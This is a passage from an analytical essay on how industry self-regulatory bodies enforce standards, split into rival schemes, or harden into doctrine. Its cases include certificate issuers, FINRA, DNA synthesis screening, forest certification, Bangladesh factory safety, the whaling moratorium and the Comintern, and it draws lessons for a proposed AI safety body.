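In April 2025 the forum voted on a proposal from Apple to cut the maximum certificate lifetime to 200 days in 2026, 100 days in 2027 and 47 days in 2029. It passed "overwhelmingly", according to Sectigo's *Vendors vote to radically slash website certificate duration* (2025). Twenty-five issuers voted in favour, five abstained and none voted against. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* argues that the browsers' support made the result inevitable, whatever the issuers thought. This probably explains part of the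 result, because issuers had learned in 2020 that a no vote achieved little. But tools for replacing certificates automatically had also become much more common, which addressed one of the main objections from issuers' customers. Some issuers also sell such tools.

The unanimous vote therefore does not show how many issuers agreed with the rule. A body whose gatekeepers can override any vote can keep members without weakening its standards. But members who expect to lose have less reason to state their objections, so the body loses a useful warning of disagreement.

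Opposing the browsers did not by itself lead to removal. Four of the twenty issuers that voted no in 2019 later lost the trust of at least one major browser: Camerfirma, TrustCor, Entrust and Chunghwa Telecom. But GoDaddy and GlobalSign also voted no and are still trusted. Issuers with weak procedures may have had more reason to fear a rule requiring them to replace certificates more often. In most of these cases the browser makers published the failures behind their decision, so outsiders could check them. TrustCor's removal is more troubling, because Mozilla and Microsoft removed it in 2022 over its links to a company that had distributed spyware, although nobody had shown that TrustCor issued a bad certificate.

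### Brokers and the Alpine case

FINRA's examiners inspect firms and its computers scan trading records for signs of abuse. If the enforcement staff bring a case, a hearing officer and two people from the industry usually decide it. The firm can appeal to a second panel within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

From 2020 to 2024, FINRA expelled about four of its roughly 3,300 member firms a year, or one in 900. In 2024 it barred about one in 3,500 of the people registered with it. That year a court objected to how quickly it could expel a firm.

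In 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine Securities, a firm in Salt Lake City, had mistreated customers, partly by charging them a monthly account fee of $5,000. The panel ordered Alpine's expulsion and told it to stop the misconduct. The expulsion went on hold while Alpine appealed, but FINRA later accused Alpine of continuing the misconduct and began a fast-track case that could have expelled it immediately. Alpine sued. *Piecing Alpine Together*, by the law firm Carlton Fields, explains Alpine's argument that FINRA was either a private body using government power without enough supervision or a government body whose officers nobody had properly appointed.

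On 22 November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had expired. The three judges agreed on this but divided 2–1 on FINRA's wider powers, according to Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review* (2024). They relied on constitutional grounds and on the practical harm to Alpine. A&O Shearman's *DC Circuit Grants Preliminary Injunction* (2024) notes that expulsion would have put the firm out of business long before the SEC could act, making a later victory worthless.

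The rest of FINRA's case could continue, and the court did not decide whether FINRA's structure was constitutional. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal. Other firms may still use the ruling. ThinkAdvisor's *DC Circuit Ruling Deals Blow to FINRA's Disciplinary Authority* (2024) quoted one observer who thought the ruling had put "a giant target on FINRA's back".

Delaying an expulsion until the SEC has reviewed it protects firms that FINRA has wrongly condemned, but it also leaves customers exposed for longer to firms that should be expelled. The constitutional problem arises because the law requires firms to belong to FINRA. A voluntary AI body that copied FINRA would be less open to this challenge, because expulsion would not legally bar a lab from doing business.

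### Does a gatekeeper explain why members stay?

A common explanation for why these bodies held together is that a gatekeeper makes leaving worthless. This fits all three systems, but other explanations do too. Nuclear utilities, for example, might stay in INPO because an accident at one plant would hurt them all, or because many of them do not compete for customers.

Fear of a shared bad reputation cannot fully explain why every nuclear operator stayed in INPO. Chemical companies had the same fear after Bhopal, yet many stayed out of Responsible Care and some left it. Unlike nuclear utilities, they did not need an insurer that expected them to belong. The comparison is rough, because there were also far more chemical companies, and one could more easily stay out unnoticed. The lack of competition does not explain much either, since INPO kept every operator even as several states opened their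 electricity markets to competition from the late 1990s.

The gatekeeper explanation is tested more strongly when members can turn to a different gatekeeper. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, sanctions stopped many foreign issuers from renewing certificates for Russian websites. The Russian government set up its own issuer and told citizens to use browsers that trusted it, such as Yandex's. Chrome, Safari and Firefox did not trust it, so its certificates worked only for people who switched browsers or changed their browser settings. Sanctions caused this split, not a breach of the forum's rules, but it supports the gatekeeper explanation because a rival system became workable only when a government and a large browser maker backed it.

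FINRA has no rival, but brokers can sometimes move to a different regulator without founding a new body. The law requires FINRA membership for brokerage but not for selling insurance or for some kinds of investment advice. In 2022 Colleen Honigsberg, Edwin Hu and Robert Jackson reported that many people who left FINRA's supervision went on giving financial advice under other regulators, and that they tended to have worse records than those who stayed.

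The UN Global Compact had no gatekeeper and did not split after its mass expulsions, but it required little of its members. A gatekeeper matters most when the rules are hard to comply with and members care about the outcome, as would be the case in a strict AI safety body.

But a gatekeeper that keeps members from leaving does not necessarily make them comply. Philadelphia Electric stayed in INPO throughout its decline, and Entrust broke rules for years while browsers still trusted it. A threat changes a member's behaviour only if the member believes the gatekeeper will carry it out.

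### Secrecy, power and size

INPO keeps its reports confidential so that plant staff will speak frankly, and expects its members not to use them in lawsuits. Residents near a plant therefore cannot learn its grade. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid. INPO's report on the incident became public only through a leak (Ideastream Public Media, 2002). Secrecy also makes INPO hard to judge. Lochbaum (2008), a nuclear safety engineer, argued that because INPO's standards are higher than the NRC's, any plant that falls below the NRC's is one that INPO has already failed to catch. That test is very strict, since no inspector catches every decline, but outsiders have no records of the declines that INPO did stop.

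The certificate system is far more open, since anyone can search the logs and read many of the discussions about an issuer's failures. Its main drawback is that it concentrates power in browser makers. Google makes the most popular browser and also issues certificates, so it can remove a competitor. No court or government has to review that decision first, whereas the SEC must now review FINRA's decision to expel Alpine before it can take effect. In 2024 the European Union passed a law that requires browsers to recognise certain certificates from issuers that European governments supervise. Browser makers and many security researchers opposed it because they feared it would stop browser makers from acting quickly against a bad issuer. Members that cannot leave a system may instead ask a government to restrain the organisation that controls access to it.

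Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, calls the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) a monopoly controlled by the big utilities, and says it has grown bloated and ignores cost. A small company with a new reactor design would have to meet INPO's standards even if they suited only older plants.

Small members may also be easier to penalize. Browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, while Symantec had about 19 months between Google's first proposal and the final cut-off. DigiNotar's case was more urgent because an attacker had taken control of its systems. But Google also had to consider that rejecting every Symantec certificate at once would have broken a large share of the web. Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, which are much smaller than Symantec, got two months' notice, although their penalty applied only to new certificates.

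The evidence on brokers is harder to interpret. FINRA expels mostly small firms, but about 90% of its members are small, so even a fair regulator would expel mostly small firms. Large firms can also pay a fine and replace the managers responsible, whereas in a small firm the owner may be the person who broke the rules.

Symantec's size delayed its removal but did not prevent it, because its customers could switch to other issuers before the deadline. Customers of the leading AI lab might not find an equally good replacement, so an insurer or government that cut the lab off might have to accept more disruption than Google did.

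## Industries that split into rival standards

Companies in the DNA, timber and clothing industries have tried to write common rules for their industry. None of these industries had a gatekeeper, like the browser makers, to deter companies from refusing the rules. In all three, some of the largest companies rejected the first standard and set up their own.

### Two codes for DNA suppliers

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order, mainly for university and pharmaceutical laboratories, but a few orders could help someone build a dangerous virus. By the mid-2000s many suppliers checked their customers and orders, each in its own way, but a few resisted checking. Seven firms formed a consortium in 2006, but it ran on volunteer labour and gradually became inactive, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Double-Edged DNA*. In 2007 five German companies founded the International Association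 Synthetic Biology (IASB), which circulated a draft code of conduct the next year.

The dispute was about what a supplier should do after its software flags an order. The IASB wanted a human expert to review the order at the supplier's expense. Maurer (2017), in *The New Self-Governance*, estimates that a PhD biologist would need up to two hours to review some orders, and calls this a significant burden when the average order cost just $10,000. If the biologist's time cost $100 an hour, a two-hour review would cost 2% of the average order's price. A supplier could afford that, but a competitor that skipped the review could charge less.

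In mid-2009 the two largest suppliers, DNA2.0 of California and GENEART of Germany, proposed an automated check without the experts. It would have been faster and cheaper, but other companies objected that it was weaker than the checks many of them already ran. Stephen Maurer, a lawyer who helped the IASB with its code, told *Nature* that the contest was "a race to the bottom" (article excerpted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Keeping genes out of terrorists' hands*). By September the two firms had backed down, but they then held secret meetings with other large suppliers about an alternative to the IASB's code.

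The IASB finished its code on 3 November 2009. Lok reported in *Gene-makers put forward security standards* that GENEART and another large supplier, Blue Heron, said the code differed little from their existing practice. Neither signed it, and on 19 November they joined DNA2.0, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in announcing the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). The five companies had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*.

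The IGSC's protocol also required human experts to review suspicious orders, and *Issues in Science and Technology* found only minor differences between it and the IASB's. The large firms objected mainly to the IASB's plan to leave technical details to an expert group that would not answer directly to the companies. They wrote the IGSC protocol in private, and only IGSC members could change it. Smaller suppliers worried that the IGSC would ignore their interests.

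Maurer's account needs some care because Maurer worked on one of the competing codes. It attributes the automated proposal to an American trade association, while the other two accounts attribute it to the companies DNA2.0 and GENEART, one of which is German. All three accounts describe the final standards as very similar.

### Government guidance and the DNA codes

On 27 November 2009 the US government published draft guidance that was voluntary and weaker than either industry code. At a workshop in January 2010, one participant warned that companies would fall to the government's level to stay competitive. According to Maurer, executives began to argue that they were already doing more than the government wanted, and talks on further private standards essentially stopped. Maurer's source for the end of the talks is Markus Fischer, the chief architect of the IASB code, who had reason to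 be disappointed.

The large suppliers kept their own standard. The government issued its first final guidance in 2010, and the industry updated its standards in 2017, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). NSCEB (2024), a US commission on biotechnology, complained that there was no unified screening process and compared two standards, the government's and the IGSC's. The IGSC had outlasted its rival, but it had no power over suppliers that never joined.

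Customers could have put pressure on those suppliers. In 2015 Carter, in *DNA Synthesis and Biosecurity*, suggested that recipients of federal research money should buy DNA only from companies that followed the guidance. The government adopted a similar condition in April 2024, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes. President Trump rescinded the order behind it in January 2025, and in May gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. More than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) was still asking whether they had done so. The government has since issued a new policy, but it covers only federally funded science, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

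Many suppliers now want a law that applies to everyone. Gammack, who heads a DNA company, warns in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a supplier that skips screening may win the order. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would require screening (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). The chief executives of major AI labs were among those who supported mandatory screening in a June 2026 open letter (GEN, 2026).

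Suppliers that already pay for screening would gain from a law that made their competitors pay too. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) lists industry support as one reason the idea has momentum, but also warns of regulatory capture, in which companies gain too much influence over their regulator. Even so, the suppliers' campaign suggests that 17 years of voluntary rules have not stopped careless firms from undercutting careful ones.

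### A strict forest label and its industry rivals

After governments failed to agree on a treaty to protect forests in 1992, the environmental group WWF organised the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), founded in 1993. The FSC uses outside auditors to check forests against its standard and lets companies label the wood. Environmental, social and economic groups must each approve its decisions. Maurer notes that this left timber producers in a permanent minority, although they bore most of the cost. Maurer roughly estimates that compliance can cost up to 10% of revenue.

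The American Forest and Paper Association, which represents large timber and paper companies, adopted its own Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in 1994. At first the SFI let companies report their progress without an independent audit. In 1999 European forest owners founded the scheme now called PEFC. Many owned small forests, for which an FSC audit was expensive compared with the value of the timber. PEFC endorses national standards that meet its criteria, and endorsed the SFI in 2005.

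Both sides found buyers. In 1999 the retailer Home Depot said it intended to move towards suppliers that met the FSC's rules, and by 2002 buyers making up about a quarter of the American market had said they preferred FSC wood. But housebuilders kept buying from small landowners at the lowest price. The FSC could therefore count on some large retailers but could not keep uncertified or rival-labelled wood out of the market.

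The area under the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) grew from 700,000 acres in 1998 to 154 million in 2008, according to the SFI, and had reached 370 million acres (150 million hectares) by its 2021 progress report. In the mid-2020s the FSC covered roughly 160 million hectares worldwide and PEFC, including the SFI, nearly 300 million. Adding these totals would count some forests twice, because they have both certificates. Area is also a poor measure of protection, because a remote forest that nobody planned to clear counts as much as one under threat.

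### Expulsions and exits in forestry

The American Forest and Paper Association required its members to take part in the SFI. By most counts, it removed more than a dozen companies that did not take part in the second half of the 1990s. BuildingGreen's *AF&PA Loses Members Over Sustainable Forestry* (1996) reported the loss of members and criticism of the SFI for lacking independent certification. The trade association was therefore willing to expel members over the weaker of the two American standards. The companies it removed could still sell timber, and they did not found a third major scheme.

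In its best-known break with a company, the FSC cut formal ties with Asia Pulp and Paper (APP), a large Indonesian producer, in 2007 over the destruction of natural rainforest. APP could no longer use the FSC's name and label, but it did not need to found a rival scheme because PEFC already existed. Plantations that supply APP later gained certificates under an Indonesian scheme that PEFC endorsed in 2014. The FSC's penalty therefore had less force than if the FSC had controlled the only recognised label.

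But APP still wanted the FSC's approval, and the two were negotiating terms for APP's return more than 15 years after the break. In 2013 APP promised to stop clearing natural forest, after a Greenpeace campaign persuaded major customers to stop buying from it. The campaign probably influenced that promise more than the loss of the FSC label six years earlier did.

Greenpeace International left the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in March 2018, after 25 years as a member. *Greenpeace leaves sustainable wood certification group* (Wright, 2018) reports its complaint that the FSC was failing to protect natural forests from exploitation. The departure did not lead to a split, and Greenpeace International said it would not join any other timber certification scheme. The FSC (2018) replied that some national Greenpeace offices, including those in Canada, the United States and New Zealand, would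 stay.

In a letter that Earthsight published, environmental groups said that the timber industry's influence at the FSC had increasingly outweighed theirs, and that this had usually led to weaker environmental standards. The groups have an interest in stricter rules, but their complaint fits Hirschman's worry about losing the members who care most about quality.

### Did competition raise forest standards?

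In *Governing Through Markets* (2004), the political scientists Benjamin Cashore, Graeme Auld and Deanna Newsom compared support for the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in British Columbia, the United States, Britain, Germany and Sweden. They distinguished between converting companies to the FSC's rules and changing the rules to suit the companies. The FSC had more success converting companies where producers exported to buyers who wanted its label, and less where forest ownership was fragmented.

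The competing schemes influenced each other. In the United States, the SFI added independent audits and gave outsiders a larger role in running it. In Britain, the FSC accepted a standard that landowners, the government and environmental groups had negotiated. Maurer also writes that the schemes converged considerably, because each needed both producers and customers and so had to appeal to the other's supporters.

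The sociologist Christine Overdevest argued in 2010 that competition had made the industry schemes progressively stricter. Campaigners published comparisons of the standards, which exposed gaps that the SFI then had reason to close. In 2020 Devin Judge-Lord, Constance McDermott and Cashore showed that such claims need careful measurement, because a standard can cover more topics without imposing costly requirements on any of them.

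There is fairly good evidence that the SFI has become stricter since the 1990s. The evidence on whether forests as a whole are better off is weaker, because nobody knows how much of the SFI's land would have joined the FSC if there had been no alternative. Some of the changes might also have happened without competition from the FSC, since the SFI's industry defenders said from early on that they meant it to improve. BuildingGreen's *Sustainable Forest Industry*, a defence of the programme, calls continuous improvement one of the programme's guiding principles.

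### Two safety programmes for Bangladesh's garment factories

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. A year earlier, unions and campaigners had proposed a binding safety agreement that would take effect once four major brands had signed. Only PVH (the American owner of Calvin Klein) and the German retailer Tchibo did. Gap took part in the talks but left without signing.

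Within weeks of the Rana Plaza factory collapse, dozens of mostly European brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. Factory owners had to repair their buildings by fixed deadlines, and each brand had to require these repairs and negotiate terms that made them affordable. If a brand failed to do this, the unions could take it to arbitration and ask a court in its home country to enforce the decision.

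Walmart, Gap and most other large North American retailers refused to sign the Accord, and many objected to the legal liability. Gap offered to sign if companies that lost in arbitration were publicly expelled instead of held legally liable. This was a much milder penalty, because an expelled company could keep buying clothes from Bangladesh. PVH and Abercrombie & Fitch, both American companies, joined the Accord, so American law did not make signing impossible.

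In July 2013, less than three months after the collapse, 17 North American companies, including Gap and Walmart, founded the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Its members also paid for inspections and promised to use only factories that met its standard. But no unions signed its agreement, and unions could not take a brand to arbitration for failing to help a factory pay for repairs.

| | Accord | Alliance |
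|---|---|---|
| Members | About 200 brands, mostly European, and trade unions | Up to 29 brands, mostly North American |
| Role of unions | Equal representation with brands on the governing committee | Advisory |
| Legal liability | Binding arbitration over a brand's duties, including its part in making repairs affordable | Mainly for unpaid contributions |
| Factories | About 1,600 | About 700 |
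| Repairs reported complete by late 2018 | About 90% | 93% |
| What happened next | Renewed in 2018, 2021 and 2023 | Closed in December 2018 |

The two repair rates are not directly comparable, because each programme counted its own list of factories and could drop those that fell behind. Suppose a programme has ten factories that each need 100 repairs. If nine finish 95 and the tenth finishes 20, the programme has completed 87.5% of its repairs. Dropping the tenth factory raises the rate to 95% without any further work.

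Several hundred factories also supplied members of both programmes, which agreed on common technical standards in late 2013 and accepted each other's inspections. Work that the Accord required could therefore improve the Alliance's figures, and vice versa. The repair rates show that a programme without union-led arbitration could get a lot of work done, but not that the Alliance would have done as well without the Accord.

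### What happened when the unions used arbitration

IndustriALL and UNI brought two cases against brands in 2016. They argued that the brands had not made suppliers repair factories on time and had not negotiated terms that made the work affordable, according to IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration*. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) records that the arbitrators ruled in September 2017 that they had the power to hear both cases. The arbitrators also kept the brands' names confidential.

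One brand settled in December 2017 and the other in January 2018, before a hearing planned for that March. The second agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund for supply-chain workers, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018). The repair money came to less than $13,500 per factory, too little for major structural work at most of them, but brands do not usually pay for repairs at the factories they buy from. IndustriALL reports that both brands had met all the terms of their settlements by July 2018.

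The cases did not cause many brands to leave. About 190 brands signed the new version of the Accord that took effect in 2018. The first version had roughly 200 signatories, according to The Independent's *Trade unions reach $2.3m settlement on Bangladeshi textile factory safety*. The new version kept arbitration and named the Permanent Court of Arbitration as its administrator. Because of the confidentiality order, outsiders cannot tell whether the two brands signed again. Confidentiality may also have made it easier for them to stay, since they could settle without publicly admitting guilt.

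The brands most afraid of liability had already refused to join the Accord in 2013, so those still in it were more likely to tolerate liability. We cannot tell from their response how Walmart or Gap would have reacted to the same cases. Neither company signed the 2021 version, which extended the agreement beyond Bangladesh.

Both programmes also met resistance inside Bangladesh. Factory owners and the government wanted more control, and court cases threatened to shut down the Accord's local office. In 2020 a new council took over the Accord's inspections and gave factory owners seats alongside brands and unions. Former Alliance members set up a smaller successor called Nirapon, but a Bangladeshi court restricted its work too. The brands could use their orders to make factories carry out repairs, but they still needed permission to operate in the country.

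### Splits before anyone was punished

| Industry | First standard | Rival standard | A prominent penalty or case under the first standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene synthesis | IASB code, 3 November 2009 | IGSC protocol, 19 November 2009 | None known |
| Forestry | FSC, 1993 | SFI, 1994 | Break with APP, 2007 |
| Garment factories | Accord, May 2013 | Alliance, July 2013 | Arbitration cases, 2016 |

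In all three industries, companies refused the first standard and founded a rival before anyone had punished them. When penalties came later, companies negotiated, paid or moved to an existing rival.

The prospect of punishment still mattered, most clearly in Bangladesh, where Gap objected to the legal liability before anyone had brought a case. But the founders of the rival bodies also objected to who would be in charge. DNA suppliers did not want an outside expert group to settle the details, timber producers faced being a permanent minority at the FSC, and the Accord in Bangladesh gave unions as many votes as brands. The DNA split is the strongest evidence that control was the main cause, because the large suppliers accepted almost the same rules once they could write them.

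These cases cannot show how often strict rules cause a split, because the industries were chosen because they split. Nuclear operators accepted demanding common standards without founding a rival to INPO. A split can also follow an actual penalty, as when three West African states left ECOWAS together after it suspended them. Similarly, the FSC suspended certificates in Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and people from its former Russian office launched a national scheme. But the FSC was responding to the war, not punishing individual companies for breaking its forestry rules.

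SAFA's founders have not yet settled its powers, and the DNA, timber and clothing companies split at this same stage. An early dispute over who writes the tests or hears appeals could therefore do more damage than the first fine. Letting every company help draft the rules might prevent such a dispute, but the IASB's open process did not persuade the largest DNA suppliers to sign. They wanted lasting control over the details, which they could not get by attending workshops.

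### When a rival standard helps

Maurer argues that competition between standards produces information that committees struggle to get. DNA companies had argued for months about whether they could afford human review. Once some firms began doing it voluntarily, the others could see that it was affordable. A company can also make vague promises in a committee, but it has to put its own standard into practice. By 2017, Maurer viewed competition between standards more favourably than the "race to the bottom" remark of 2009 suggested.

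The DNA case is good evidence that a rival standard isn't necessarily weaker. The large suppliers first planned a purely automated check, but their final protocol included human review, partly because other companies criticised the original plan. The SFI's later changes also support this. In Bangladesh, the Alliance brought inspections to factories whose customers had refused the Accord, so it might have raised safety even if the Accord was the better agreement.

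Whether a weaker rival standard does more good than harm depends on what its members would have done without it. Suppose a strict forest standard provides 10 units of protection per hectare and a weaker rival provides 4. The rival adds 4 units for each hectare that would otherwise have been uncertified, and loses 6 for each that would have joined the strict standard. It increases total protection only if more than 60% of its land would otherwise have been uncertified. If the rival also causes the strict standard to lower its requirements, that share has to be higher.

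For weakest-link dangers, however, a looser body could reduce the risk by persuading the most reckless AI lab to accept some rules instead of none. For a company like Meta, which is unwilling to join SAFA, a looser body might be better than none. But the gain could disappear if companies that would have joined SAFA chose the looser body instead, as the forum shopping model suggests they might.

Competition also has drawbacks. The forest schemes have spent years attacking each other, and industry observers told Maurer's sources that the money could have gone to extending certification to new forests. Competing food safety standards caused a similar problem in the early 2000s, when suppliers to European supermarkets had to satisfy several sets of rules. In 2004, thirteen retailers tried to replace three national standards with a single new one, but the three stayed in use alongside it.

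In 2000 another group of retailers launched the Global Food Safety Initiative to decide which existing standards were good enough. By 2006 it had approved all four, and the initiative covered about 65% of the world's retail food sales. Suppliers could still choose between standards, but they needed an approved one to sell to the participating retailers. Large customers or insurers could set a similar minimum for AI safety bodies if they were willing to turn away a leading lab whose chosen body fell below it.

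## Standards that hardened into doctrine

Companies usually accept a shared rule on the understanding that it will change as they learn more, but sometimes it doesn't. Critics accused the international bodies for whaling, communism and psychoanalysis of enforcing an orthodoxy, and all three bodies lost members over it. They meet, to different degrees, the three-part test for an orthodoxy: a required belief or method, punishment of harmless dissent, and resistance to evidence.

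### A pause in whaling that became permanent

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) grew out of a 1946 treaty that aimed to conserve whales so that the whaling industry could continue. Its early limits were too loose to achieve this. Hurd (2012) notes in *Almost Saving Whales* that annual quotas were sometimes so high that whalers did not fill them, and puts the 1961 catch at about 66,000 whales.

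A country can join the International Whaling Commission (IWC) by notifying the US government, whether or not it hunts whales. In 1979 the commission had 23 members, 10 of which hunted whales commercially, according to *Thirty-First Annual Meeting of the International Whaling Commission, 1979* (2009). Greenpeace's *International Whaling Commission* describes how, from that year, more and more countries that had never hunted whales but wanted to protect them joined. By 1982 they had enough votes to set the limit for all commercial whaling at zero, starting with the 1985/86 season. The vote was 25 to 7, according to EIA's *Celebrating the global ban on commercial whaling* (2022). That was one vote more than the required three-quarters majority.

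The whaling moratorium was written as a pause. It required the commission to assess the effects on whale stocks by 1990 at the latest and to consider other catch limits. The commission's scientists spent eight years developing a formula for safe limits that allowed for bad data and environmental disasters, and in 1992 they unanimously recommended a draft. A year later the commission declined to adopt the finished version. Philip Hammond, the scientific committee's chairman, resigned and said the reasons for the decision "were nothing to do with science", according to The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*.

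The commission adopted the formula in 1994 but would not use it until members had agreed on an inspection system. Those talks reached an impasse in 2006. Morishita (2013), in *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium*, says that whenever the whaling countries accepted a condition, their opponents proposed another. Perry, in *Is the International Whaling Commission a ‘zombie’ organisation that should be disbanded?*, blames the whaling countries for refusing transparent inspections. Morishita has represented Japan at the commission and Perry campaigns against whaling, so neither is neutral. *The 'moratorium'*, by the International Whaling Commission, records real disagreements about observers, DNA records and costs. But it shows that some governments objected to any link between agreeing on inspections and lifting the ban, so better inspections would probably not have satisfied them.

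The voting rule helped make the pause on commercial whaling permanent. Ending the ban required three quarters of the votes. In 2005 Japan proposed an inspection scheme that would also have lifted the ban, and lost by 29 votes to 23. If the 1982 text had instead made the zero limit expire in 1990 unless three quarters of members renewed it, those 23 votes would have been more than enough to block renewal. An AI safety body that agrees to a temporary halt would also have to choose whether the halt continues or ends when its members deadlock.

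### Iceland and Japan leave

In April 1992 Iceland joined Norway, Greenland and the Faroe Islands in founding the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission, which favours managed hunting. Iceland left the International Whaling Commission (IWC) later that year, but the split was only partial because Norway stayed in the IWC. The whaling treaty lets a government exempt itself from a new rule by objecting to it in time, and Norway used its objection to resume commercial whaling in 1993.

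Iceland resumed commercial whaling only in 2006, after rejoining the IWC in 2002 with a reservation that exempted it from the ban. Some members refused to recognise its membership. Access to buyers may help explain its return, since Japan, the main export market, had restricted imports of whale products from countries outside the IWC, and the rival commission could offer Iceland a friendlier forum but could not give it access to that market.

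Japan had objected to the ban too, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. It kept killing whales under scientific research permits and recruited new members that would vote with it. The Independent's *Japan buys votes to take control of whaling body* predicted that 37 members would side with Japan and 30 would oppose it. In 2006 the commission declared by a majority of one that the ban was no longer necessary, but the declaration had no legal force. IISD (2018) reported that the commission reaffirmed the ban in 2018 and did not pass Japan's package of reforms. When Japan left the next year, it resumed commercial whaling in its own waters but stopped whaling in the Antarctic, which the ban's supporters had spent decades trying to protect.

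The ban has outlasted these departures. At a meeting in Hobart in October 2026, the side backing a resolution that could have led to the ban's end withdrew it, according to *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026). At the same meeting, a proposed South Atlantic whale sanctuary fell four votes short of the three-quarters majority it needed (Rhein-Zeitung, *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*, 2026), so the voting rule blocks both camps. Iceland's government plans to submit a bill in February 2027 to ban whaling permanently, according to The Straits Times' *Iceland to propose whaling ban next February, leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026).

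### A new purpose or a broken promise?

Morishita argues that the commission broke its own rule. The 1982 text tied the ban to scientific advice, and several governments that supported it said at the time that they wanted a pause. Britain's delegation said in 1981 that it had in mind "a moratorium and not a permanent ban". *Science and policy in the International Whaling Commission* (2019) similarly says that the commission first became more careful because its science improved, then gave little weight to science once the dispute became about values.

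The ban's defenders reply that members may change their minds about what a treaty is for. According to Just Food, the British minister Elliot Morley accepted that the IWC was set up for sustainable whaling, but said that "all organisations have to evolve". Evidence that whales are plentiful does not count against a government's view that killing them is wrong. By the commission's own account, disagreement about whether whaling was acceptable already played a part in 1982. A letter in The Independent's *Politics and science in the whaling debate* also disputed the science, arguing that nobody outside the committee had yet established that its computer simulations were right.

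The change of purpose would be easier to defend if members had openly amended the treaty. Instead, they kept a text that committed them to a scientific review, though many of them did not intend to act on the result. They were more candid in 1994, when they created a sanctuary around Antarctica and wrote that its ban on commercial whaling applied regardless of the condition of whale stocks.

Members also turned down a compromise, negotiated between 2007 and 2010, that would have allowed some whaling in return for lower catches. Hurd estimates that it might have cut the annual kill from about 2,000 whales to fewer than 1,000, but campaigners on both sides attacked it and it collapsed. Hurd concludes that the ban's supporters had become unwilling to compromise on it and preferred a formal limit of zero to a smaller hunt. They also had a practical argument. Perry says the ban stops new countries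 from starting to hunt, and a legal quota might have weakened that barrier.

The whaling ban is at most a partial orthodoxy by the three-part test. It has stayed in place despite evidence about stocks, and it forbids hunts that the scientists' formula would allow. But members don't have to believe in it. Norway has denounced the ban for decades and kept its seat and vote, and the opt-out let the commission keep a rule that several members rejected. The ban also coincided with a huge fall in whaling, to 386 whales in 1989 by Hurd's figures, although catches later rose again.

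### The Twenty-one Conditions

The Communist International, or Comintern, meets the test much more clearly. Lenin's government founded it in Moscow in 1919 to unite revolutionary parties around the world. By mid-1920 large socialist parties wanted to join, and the Comintern's leaders feared that many of these parties' politicians were insincere. Its chairman, Grigory Zinoviev, was worried about adverse selection. In a speech recorded in the Comintern's minutes, he quoted an Italian moderate, Modigliani, as saying that membership meant only sending a postcard once a fortnight.

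Giacinto Serrati, an Italian socialist leader, told the congress that nobody had a "sincerometer" to measure whether applicants meant what they said. The congress then wrote one, in the form of twenty-one conditions of admission. Riddell (2022), in *The Comintern’s Twenty-One Conditions, 1920*, gives the full text. It includes these requirements:

- Condition 2: replace moderates in every responsible post with tested communists, even inexperienced ones.
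- Condition 7: break completely with moderate politics. The text names seven politicians whom the Comintern would not tolerate as members, including Filippo Turati of Italy and Jean Longuet of France.
- Condition 13: carry out periodic purges where the party operates legally.
- Condition 20: fill at least two thirds of the central committee with people who had publicly supported joining before the congress.
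- Condition 21: expel any party member who rejects the conditions on principle.

An early draft of condition 7 named only Italians. Zinoviev explained that the drafting commission added moderates from other countries to "brand" them too. To join, a party therefore had to punish particular colleagues, and then anyone who objected to the terms, as well as change its own conduct. Three large parties split over this within six months.

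| Congress | Votes for the pro-Comintern side | Other votes | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Independent Social Democrats, Halle, October 1920 | 236 (237 in some accounts) | 156 | The majority merged with the German Communist Party, and most of the minority rejoined the Social Democrats in 1922 |
| French Socialists, Tours, December 1920 | About 3,200 mandates | About 1,000, and some 400 abstentions | The majority became the Communist Party, and the minority kept the Socialist Party going |
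| Italian Socialists, Livorno, January 1921 | 58,783 | 98,028 for Serrati's group and 14,695 for the moderates | The communists walked out and founded their own party |

The Livorno congress is the clearest example of how a demand to punish others can drive away willing members. The Italian party had joined the Comintern in 1919, and Serrati's group, which won 57% of the vote, wanted to stay in it. But the group would not expel Turati's moderates, who won less than 9%. Because the Comintern insisted, it lost both groups and kept only the 34% who walked out. At Tours, Longuet's supporters were also willing to join with reservations. The French majority did not accept every condition either, and the congress held no separate vote on the conditions.

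These parties might have split anyway. Their members already disagreed about the First World War and about whether to attempt a revolution, and the Russian Revolution had made both disputes more bitter. The conditions determined when the parties split and where the dividing line fell, which put people who wanted to belong on the same side as people who did not.

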